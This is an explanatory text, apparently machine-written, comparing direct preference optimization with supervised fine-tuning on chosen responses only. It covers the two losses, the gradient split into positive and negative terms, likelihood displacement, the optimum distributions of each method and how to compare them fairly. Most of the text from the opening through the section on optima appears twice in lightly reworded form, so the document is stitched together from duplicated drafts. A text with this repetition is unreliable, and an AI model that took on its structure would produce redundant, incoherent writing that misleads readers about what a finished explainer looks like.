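# Preference optimization compared with supervised tuning on the preferred responses alone

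## The two methods and the term that separates them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a language model on written answers. SFT raises the probability that the model assigns to a given set of target answers. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and widens the gap in probability between them. Developers apply both methods after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to turn the model into a usable assistant.

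A dataset made for DPO can also be used for SFT by keeping the better answer of each pair, discarding the worse one, and training the model to imitate what remains. SFT takes less computation, because DPO has to process two answers per prompt and also needs probabilities from a second, frozen model. The benefit of DPO's extra computation depends on what the worse answer contributes to training, which is a single term in the gradient.

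### Preference pairs and the order of training

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge (a person or another language model) has marked as better. The better one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues between people and an AI assistant, each transcript ends with two candidate replies from a language model and a label for the one that a human preferred. The label is only relative, since both replies may be bad. Chosen-only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nonetheless discards the rejected responses and trains the model to imitate every chosen one.

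Both methods work with the log-probability of a whole response. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a response is the product of these token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. A response of a few hundred tokens can easily have a log-probability of −100 or lower. A change of 1 in log-probability multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7.

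SFT usually comes before DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, outlines a method that starts with a model already trained by SFT on high-quality examples. This model produces two responses per prompt, people label the better one, and DPO then trains the model on the labelled pairs. Throughout this training, a frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, against which DPO measures how far each response's probability has moved.

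Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model for the Anthropic dialogues, so they made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen responses alone, and then ran DPO from it. Chosen-only SFT is therefore the first stage of DPO in that experiment, and comparing the two measures what the second stage adds. In their experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, they already had a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and both chosen-only SFT and DPO started from it as alternative second stages. A claim that DPO beats SFT could rest on either comparison, so it helps to know which one.

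### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For chosen-only SFT it is

L_SFT(θ) = −E log π_θ(y⁺ | x)

Here x is the prompt and y⁺ is the chosen response. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. π_θ(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model gives to the chosen response, given the prompt. E is the average over the dataset. The minus sign makes the loss low when this probability is high. The rejected response y⁻ does not appear in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues call this procedure Preferred-FT.

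The DPO loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The new symbols are π_ref, the reference model; β (beta), a positive number that the developer sets; and σ, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref, the amount by which its log-probability has changed since training started. Its implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin, m, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss for one pair is −log σ(m). It equals 0.69 at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference model are identical and m is 0, and it falls towards zero as the margin grows.

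The word "reward" comes from the older method that DPO replaces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model r(x, y) to the preference labels, then trains the language model to earn a high reward while a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the distance between two distributions), holds it near the reference model. This problem has a known solution:

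π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. What Rafailov and colleagues noticed is that nobody has to. Solving the equation for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at σ of the difference of their rewards. Both responses belong to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel in the difference, and what is left is the expression inside the DPO loss. Minimizing that loss amounts to fitting the preference labels by maximum likelihood, with the language model itself in the place of the reward model.

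The drawback of this cancellation is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, not on the level of either. Log-ratios of +5 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one give the same margin as +2 and −3, or −20 and −25, although in the last case the model has become about 485 million times less likely to produce the chosen response. The SFT loss, by contrast, falls only if the chosen response's log-probability rises.

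### The gradient and its two parts

Training lowers a loss in small steps against its gradient, the vector that holds the loss's rate of change with respect to each parameter. The DPO gradient takes two applications of the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing, so the gradient of m is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For one pair this gives

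∇L_DPO = −β σ(−m) · [ ∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x) ]

(A reader who follows the derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper will find chosen and rejected swapped inside the sigmoid there. The form in its main text is the correct one.)

A step against this gradient has two parts. The positive term moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response, which is exactly the direction of SFT on that response. The negative gradient moves them in the direction that lowers the log-probability of the rejected response. Both parts have the same weight, σ(−m), the sigmoid of minus the margin. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write DPO this way in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, as the sum of a positive and a negative loss with a common weight, which they treat as a constant when differentiating.

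For example, suppose beta is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 3. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the weight is σ(−0.5), about 0.38. The weight was 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, and it would be about 0.62 if the margin were −0.5. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore count for more, and a pair's weight approaches zero as its margin grows.

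Each pair's weight falls slowly when beta is small. The weight drops to 0.1 at a margin of 2.2, which takes a gap of 22 between the two log-ratios when beta is 0.1. When beta is 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, a gap of 4.4 is enough. In this sense a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference, because each pair's effect on training fades at a smaller gap.

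The weight matters a good deal in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an unlikelihood baseline, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without any weight. The resulting model produced long strings of the word "when" instead of summaries of Reddit posts, and they left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons. They attribute the failure to the unconstrained minimization of the rejected response's likelihood. This is plausible because a log-probability has no lower bound, so an unweighted loss can keep falling as long as the rejected response keeps losing probability, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

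DPO without its negative gradient is weighted SFT. For each pair, it updates the model in the same direction as chosen-only SFT, but it can weight some pairs more than others. On the first step, all weights are 0.5, so every pair counts equally. The weights later diverge, and because they depend on a margin that includes the rejected response's log-ratio, weighted SFT still makes some use of the rejected responses to set how much to train on each chosen response. It becomes plain SFT only if the weight is also held constant. An experiment that compares DPO with chosen-only SFT therefore changes both the negative gradient and the weighting, along with any differences in learning rate and training length.

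### One small update

One part raises the probability of the preferred response and the other lowers the probability of the rejected one, but their effects are not separate in a neural network because both probabilities depend on the same parameters. A step that raises one probability usually changes the other as well.

For a small step the size of this side effect is easy to calculate. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected one. To first order, a step changes the log-probability of a response by the inner product of that response's gradient with the step (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up). SFT on the chosen response steps along g⁺. DPO steps along g⁺ − g⁻. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the result for DPO:

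change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ the inner product of the two, and C the learning rate times β times the weight. For SFT on the chosen response the corresponding changes are proportional to ‖g⁺‖² and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩.

Now let the chosen gradient have squared length 4, the rejected gradient squared length 9, and let their inner product be 5. (The vectors (2, 0) and (2.5, 1.66) will do.) Leaving out the common step size, the changes are these:

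| Step | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive term alone (SFT on the chosen response) | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| Negative gradient alone | −5 | −9 | +4 |
| Both (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |

SFT makes the chosen response more likely, but it raises the likelihood of the rejected response even more. The SFT loss does not measure this second increase. DPO widens the gap between the two by 3, even though both become less likely. The positive term alone would have narrowed the gap, so in this example all of the widening comes from the negative gradient. The negative gradient also outweighs the positive term on the chosen response, which is why that response becomes less likely.

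If the inner product were 3 instead of 5, DPO would change the chosen response's log-probability by +1 and the rejected one's by −6, which is the outcome most people have in mind when they describe the method. If the inner product stayed at 5 but the squared lengths were swapped, with 9 for the chosen gradient and 4 for the rejected one, the changes would be +4 and +1, so the rejected response would also gain. The gap between the two log-probabilities grows in all of these cases, because its change is proportional to the squared length of g⁺ − g⁻, which cannot be negative. Yuan and colleagues show that the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. They also report that the rejected gradient was often the longer of the two in their experiments, which is the case where both responses can fall. A fall in the probability of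 chosen responses while the preference loss improves is called likelihood displacement.

Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy of a closely related first-order calculation. They used gradient inner products to predict how a single update would change a model's loss on a set of responses to held-out prompts. At checkpoints across training, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual changes was close to 1, both for DPO and for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The predictions could still be off by a constant factor, but only the direction of change matters here.

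The formulas describe plain gradient descent on one pair, and the training by Rafailov and colleagues differed in both respects. They used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the relevant inner products are rescaled and the order of the three quantities may change. They also trained on batches of many pairs (64 by default), and a response's log-probability moves with all of their gradients together. The example shows what can happen in one update, but how often it happens has to be measured.

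### Where each method ends up

A single step is a poor guide to where training leads. To find that out, one can ask which distribution over responses would minimize each loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) states that the SFT loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches that of the training data. This is because the average loss equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is zero only when the two distributions match. In chosen-only SFT, the data are the chosen responses, with distribution p⁺(y | x). The model therefore tends to p⁺, and the optimum does not depend on the reference model.

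The corresponding result for DPO is Theorem 4.3 of Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Let p⁻(y | x) be the distribution of the rejected responses, and assume that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from p⁺ and p⁻. The DPO loss is then smallest at

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". Pan and colleagues prove this by setting a functional derivative to zero. There is a shorter route. Take any two responses, A and B, and look at all the pairs in the data that consist of these two. A is the chosen one with a frequency proportional to p⁺(A)·p⁻(B), and B with a frequency proportional to p⁺(B)·p⁻(A). The odds in favour of A are thus the ratio p⁺/p⁻ for A divided by the same ratio for B. DPO is a logistic regression on such comparisons, and its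 loss is smallest when the odds that the model implies, e^m, equal the odds in the data. Taking logarithms, the implicit reward of each response must equal log(p⁺/p⁻) plus a constant, and the formula follows.

An example with three possible responses shows the difference. The upper part of the table gives the input distributions, and the lower part gives the optima.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
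|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chosen responses | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Rejected responses | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Optimum of chosen-only SFT | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Optimum of DPO, beta 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Optimum of DPO, beta 1 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Optimum of DPO, beta 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

Response B makes up 40 percent of the chosen responses, so chosen-only SFT leaves its probability at 0.40. It makes up an even larger share of the rejected responses, so DPO at beta 1 cuts its probability to 0.27. A response can be common among the chosen ones merely because the source of the data produces it often. Chosen-only SFT cannot distinguish this from quality. In DPO, the frequency with which the source produces the response cancels in the ratio p⁺/p⁻.

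The same division prevents DPO from teaching a good habit that the chosen and rejected responses share, which SFT can teach. Suppose that 80 percent of the chosen and 80 percent of the rejected responses lay out their reasoning in steps, and that the reference model does so 20 percent of the time. Chosen-only SFT moves the model towards 80 percent. At the DPO optimum, the ratio for this habit is 1, so its rate stays near 20 percent, as long as the habit is not correlated with something else that the judges favoured. Much of the later disagreement about whether rejected responses help comes largely from differences in which of these two situations the datasets resemble.

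## The two methods and the term that separates them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to assign a higher probability to a given set of target answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and widens the gap in probability between them. Developers use both methods after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to make the model a usable assistant.

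A DPO dataset can also be used for SFT by training the model to imitate only the better answer in each pair. SFT takes less computation, because DPO has to process two answers per prompt and also needs probabilities from a second, frozen model. The benefit of DPO's extra computation depends on what the worse answer contributes to training, and most of that contribution comes from a single term of the gradient.

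### Preference pairs and the order of training

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge (a person or another language model) has marked as better. The better one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues between people and an AI assistant, each transcript ends with two candidate replies from a language model and a label for the one a person preferred. Because the label is relative, the chosen reply may be only the less bad of two bad ones. Chosen-only SFT discards the rejected responses and trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including the bad ones.

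Both methods use the log-probability of a whole response. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning each possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. A response of a few hundred tokens can easily have a log-probability of −100 or lower. Adding 1 to the log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

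SFT usually comes before DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, starts with a model that has already gone through SFT on high-quality examples. In the paper's outline of the method, this model produces two responses per prompt, people label the better one, and DPO trains the model on the labelled pairs. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, against which DPO measures how far each response's probability has moved.

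No suitable SFT model existed for the Anthropic dialogues, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen responses alone, and then ran DPO from it. In that experiment, chosen-only SFT is the first stage of DPO, and comparing the two measures what the second stage adds. In their experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, a model with SFT on human-written summaries already existed, and both chosen-only SFT and DPO started from it as alternative second stages. Readers who see a claim that DPO beats SFT should check which of these comparisons it is based on.

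### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For chosen-only SFT it is

L_SFT(θ) = −E log π_θ(y⁺ | x)

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. π_θ(y⁺ | x) is the probability the model gives to y⁺ given x, and E is the average over the dataset. The minus sign turns a high probability into a low loss. The rejected response, y⁻, does not appear in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues call this procedure Preferred-FT.

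The DPO loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The new symbols are π_ref, the reference model; β (beta), a positive number that the developer sets; and σ, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref, which is how much its log-probability has changed since training began. Its implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. The expression inside the sigmoid is the margin, m, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss for one pair is −log σ(m). It equals 0.69 at the start of training, when the trained and reference models are identical and m is 0, and falls towards zero as the margin grows.

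The word "reward" comes from the older method that DPO replaces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model r(x, y) to the preference labels. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward, while a penalty holds the model near the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. This problem has a known solution:

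π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Solving the equation for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at σ of the difference of their rewards. Both responses belong to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel in the difference, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss. Minimizing that loss amounts to fitting the preference labels by maximum likelihood, with the language model itself in the place of the reward model.

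After the cancellation, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it does not constrain the level of either one. Chosen and rejected log-ratios of +5 and 0 give the same margin as +2 and −3 or −20 and −25, although in the last case the model has become about 485 million times less likely to produce the chosen response. The SFT loss for a given pair, by contrast, falls only if the chosen response's log-probability rises.

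### The gradient and its two parts

Training lowers a loss in small steps against its gradient, the vector that holds the loss's rate of change with respect to each parameter. The DPO gradient takes two applications of the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing, so the gradient of m is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For one pair this gives

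∇L_DPO = −β σ(−m) · [ ∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x) ]

(A reader who follows the derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper will find chosen and rejected swapped inside the sigmoid there. The form in its main text is the correct one.)

A step against this gradient has two parts. The positive term moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response, which is also the direction of SFT on that response. The negative gradient moves them in the direction that lowers the log-probability of the rejected response. Both parts have the same weight, σ(−m), the sigmoid of minus the margin. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise write DPO as the sum of a positive and a negative loss, with a common weight that they treat as a constant during differentiation.

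Suppose beta is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 3. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the weight is σ(−0.5), or about 0.38, down from 0.5 for every pair at the start. If the model had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.5, the weight would be 0.62. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore count for more in training, and pairs that it orders correctly count for less and less as the margin grows.

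The weight on a preference pair falls slowly when beta is small. It drops to 0.1 only when the margin, which is beta times the gap between the two log-ratios, reaches 2.2. That takes a gap of 22 when beta is 0.1, but only 4.4 when beta is 0.5, the value Rafailov et al. used for summarization. This is why, in practice, a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference.

The weight matters a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without any weight. On Reddit posts, the model produced long strings of the word "when" instead of summaries, and they left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons. They attribute the failure to the unconstrained minimization of the rejected response's likelihood. This is plausible because a log-probability has no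 lower bound, so an unweighted loss can keep falling as long as the rejected response keeps losing probability, whereas DPO's weight shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows.

DPO without its negative gradient is weighted SFT. The update for each pair has the same direction as in chosen-only SFT, but the pairs are weighted differently. On the first step every weight is 0.5, so all pairs count equally, as they do in chosen-only SFT. The weights diverge in later steps. Because the margin includes the rejected response's log-ratio, weighted SFT still uses the rejected responses to set how much each chosen response counts. It becomes plain SFT only if the weights are also held constant. An experiment that compares DPO with chosen-only SFT therefore changes both the downward push on rejected responses and the weighting, in addition to any differences in learning rate and training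 length.

### One small update

One part raises the probability of the preferred response and the other lowers that of the rejected response. In a neural network these effects mix, because both probabilities depend on the same parameters. A step that raises one usually changes the other as well.

For a small step the size of this side effect is easy to calculate. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected one. To first order, a step changes the log-probability of a response by the inner product of that response's gradient with the step (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up). SFT on the chosen response steps along g⁺. DPO steps along g⁺ − g⁻. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the result for DPO:

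change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

where ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ the inner product of the two, and C the learning rate times β times the weight. For SFT on the chosen response the corresponding changes are proportional to ‖g⁺‖² and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩.

Now let the chosen gradient have squared length 4, the rejected gradient squared length 9, and let their inner product be 5. (The vectors (2, 0) and (2.5, 1.66) will do.) Leaving out the common step size, the changes are these:

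| Step | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive term alone (SFT on the chosen response) | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| Negative gradient alone | −5 | −9 | +4 |
| Both (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |

SFT raises the chosen response but raises the rejected response even more, and the SFT loss has no penalty for that. DPO widens the gap by 3, while both responses become less likely. The positive term alone would have narrowed the gap, so in this example the negative gradient accounts for all of the widening. The negative gradient also lowers the chosen response by more than the positive term raises it.

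If the inner product were 3 instead of 5, DPO would change the chosen log-probability by +1 and the rejected one by −6, which is the outcome most people have in mind when they describe the method. If the inner product were 5 but the squared lengths were 9 for the chosen gradient and 4 for the rejected one, the changes would be +4 and +1, so the rejected response would also gain. The gap between the log-probabilities grows in all of these cases because its change is proportional to the squared length of g⁺ − g⁻, which cannot be negative. Yuan and colleagues show that the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. They also report that the rejected gradient was often the longer of the two, which is the configuration in which both responses can fall. A fall in the probability of chosen responses while the preference loss improves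 is called likelihood displacement.

Wang and colleagues tested a closely related first-order calculation. They used gradient inner products to predict how a single update would change a model's loss on a set of responses to held-out prompts, then compared the prediction with the actual change at checkpoints across training. The squared correlation was close to 1 for both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The predictions could still be off by a constant factor, but the direction of change is what matters here.

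The formulas describe plain gradient descent on one pair, but Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. This rescales the relevant inner products and may change their order. A training batch also contains many pairs (64 in their default setting), and all of their gradients together affect a response's log-probability. The example shows what can happen in one update, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

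### Where each method would end up

The end point of training is hard to infer from a single step. One way to study it is to ask which distribution over responses would minimize each loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, state that SFT loss in general reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches that of the training responses. This is because the average loss equals, apart from a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Chosen-only SFT trains on the chosen responses, so the model tends to their distribution, p⁺(y | x), and the optimum does not depend on the reference model.

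The corresponding result for DPO is a theorem of Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Let p⁻(y | x) be the distribution of the rejected responses, and assume that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from p⁺ and p⁻. The DPO loss is then smallest at

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". Pan and colleagues prove this by setting a functional derivative to zero. There is a shorter route. Take any two responses, A and B, and look at all the pairs in the data that consist of these two. A is the chosen one with a frequency proportional to p⁺(A)·p⁻(B), and B with a frequency proportional to p⁺(B)·p⁻(A). The odds in favour of A are thus the ratio p⁺/p⁻ for A divided by the same ratio for B. DPO is a logistic regression on such comparisons, and its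 loss is smallest when the odds that the model implies, e^m, equal the odds in the data. Taking logarithms, the implicit reward of each response must equal log(p⁺/p⁻) plus a constant, and the formula follows.

An example with three possible responses shows the difference. The first three rows of the table are the input distributions, and the remaining rows are the resulting optima.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
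|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chosen responses | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Rejected responses | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Optimum of chosen-only SFT | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Optimum of DPO, beta 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Optimum of DPO, beta 1 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Optimum of DPO, beta 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

Response B makes up 40 percent of the chosen responses, so chosen-only SFT gives it a probability of 0.40. It makes up an even larger share of the rejected responses, so DPO at beta 1 reduces its probability to 0.27. A response can be common among the chosen ones simply because the source of the data produces it often. Chosen-only SFT can't separate this effect from quality, whereas DPO divides it out through the ratio p⁺/p⁻.

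The same division also keeps DPO from teaching a good habit that the chosen and rejected responses share. Suppose that 80 percent of the chosen and 80 percent of the rejected responses lay out their reasoning in steps, and that the reference model does so 20 percent of the time. Chosen-only SFT moves the model towards 80 percent. In the DPO optimum, the habit has a ratio of 1 and stays near 20 percent, unless it is correlated with something else the judges favoured. On this reasoning, a dataset whose main value lies in what both responses share suits SFT better than DPO.

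The two optima coincide in the special case where the rejected responses follow the reference distribution and beta is 1, because π_ref then cancels against p⁻ in the formula and leaves p⁺. Pan and colleagues point this out and give a related result for rejected responses sampled during training. Chen and colleagues had earlier reached the same formula in a different way. Their method, SPIN, needs no judge because it treats the human-written response as chosen and a response from the current model as rejected. Its loss is the DPO loss with a parameter λ in place of beta. At λ = 1 the optimum is the distribution of the human-written responses, which is also SFT's target.

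This case is narrower than it looks, because Pan and colleagues put the usual choices of beta between 0.03 and 0.1, which makes the exponent 1/β between 10 and 33. If the rejected responses in the example follow the reference distribution and beta is 0.1, response A has a probability above 0.9999 in the DPO optimum, against 0.50 under chosen-only SFT. Training runs stop well short of this extreme because they use small learning rates and few passes over the data. The formula is therefore better evidence of the direction in which DPO moves a model than of where the model will be when training stops.

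### The assumptions, and what a finite dataset does to them

Independence fails even in the standard pipeline, where the same model writes both responses and a judge then sorts them. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, each with probability one half under the reference model, and judges prefer A to B nine times in ten. Half of the pairs contain two identical responses, so their labels carry no information. Across all pairs, A makes up 70 percent of the chosen responses and 30 percent of the rejected ones. Chosen-only SFT therefore moves the probability of A toward 0.70. At beta 1, the formula predicts a probability of 0.84 for DPO, but the DPO loss is actually lowest at 0.90, because only the mixed pairs affect the loss and A is chosen in nine out of ten of those. The formula is wrong here because the judge's verdict makes the two responses in a pair dependent on each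 other. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the older solution, the reference model times exp(r/β), is exact.

Chosen-only SFT in this pipeline can also at most double a response's reference probability, a limit the DPO optimum does not have. With two samples per prompt from the reference model, a response's frequency among the chosen ones is twice its reference probability times its chance of beating a random sample, and that chance is at most 1. An excellent response that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts can therefore rise to at most twice in a thousand, unless one repeats the procedure with fresh samples.

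The formula also requires full support, meaning that every possible response must have nonzero probability under p⁺, p⁻ and the reference model. Real datasets violate this because a typical prompt has only one chosen and one rejected response. Estimated from these data, the ratio p⁺/p⁻ is infinite for the chosen response, zero for the rejected one, and undefined (0/0) for every other response.

If ten judges compare the same two responses and nine prefer A, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, about 2.2. A single label amounts to a frequency of 100 percent, and σ(m) reaches 1 only at an infinite margin, whatever the value of beta. Beta then affects how fast the gradient weakens but doesn't limit how far the model can drift. The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose that both responses start at a log-probability of −100, and that training takes the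 chosen one to −150 and the rejected one to −250. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 10 and the loss is below 0.0001, even though the model will practically never produce the chosen response again.

Chosen-only SFT also has a problem with finite data. Its minimum puts probability 1 on the one chosen response to each training prompt, which is memorization and may be far from p⁺. But that minimum does determine where the probability goes, whereas the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not. Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step leaves unchanged the probability of any response that the data never cover, but their proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio independently. That assumption fails for a network with shared parameters, and the probabilities have to sum to one in any case. In the update worked out above, with changes of −1 and −4, both responses lose probability,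 so responses outside the pair must gain it.

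## Direct comparisons on the same preference pairs

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The formulas for the two methods give the direction in which each one moves a model, but not how much its answers improve. To measure that, researchers train one model with chosen-only SFT and another with DPO, then compare their answers. Both should start from the same checkpoint, and SFT should use the prompts and chosen responses from the same pairs that DPO uses. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the rejected responses with the effects of a different checkpoint or different data.

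A fair comparison needs a separate learning-rate search for each method, because the two losses work best at different rates. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face trained a chat model from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used a peak learning rate of 0.00002 for SFT and 0.0000005 for DPO, a fortyfold difference. Using the same rate for both would probably have handicapped one of the methods.

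Training length is also easy to mismatch, because one epoch of each method can involve very different numbers of updates. In the Zephyr recipe, an SFT batch holds 512 sequences and a DPO batch holds 32 pairs, so one pass over 64,000 examples takes at most 125 updates with SFT and 2,000 with DPO.

The last thing to control is the distance from the reference model. A model that moves further away often earns more reward, so a higher score may only mean that one method moved the model further in the same amount of training. In DPO, beta partly controls this distance. Chosen-only SFT has no such setting, so the distance depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. Researchers can control for distance by plotting reward against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model and comparing the methods at equal divergence.

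Response length is a further confound, since judges tend to favour longer answers whether or not the content is better.

### The baseline in the DPO paper

The paper that introduced DPO contains one comparison at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small older model, to continue the openings of movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and supplied the true reward, so they could measure success exactly. DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence they plotted. However, they tried four values of beta for DPO, from 0.05 to 5, but varied only the random seed for chosen-only SFT.

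In the Reddit summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO and chosen-only SFT from the same starting model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, even though beta had barely been tuned. Chosen-only SFT did not improve significantly on the starting model. Human judges also compared summaries from DPO and the starting model with those of a PPO-trained model. They preferred DPO's summaries in 58 percent of comparisons and the starting model's in 43 percent, so the evidence for DPO's advantage does not depend only on GPT-4's judgments.

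The weak result for chosen-only SFT makes sense because the summaries in the preference pairs were sampled from a different model with similar training. The starting model could already write most of them, and imitating the better of two such samples can at most double a response's probability, as the previous section showed.

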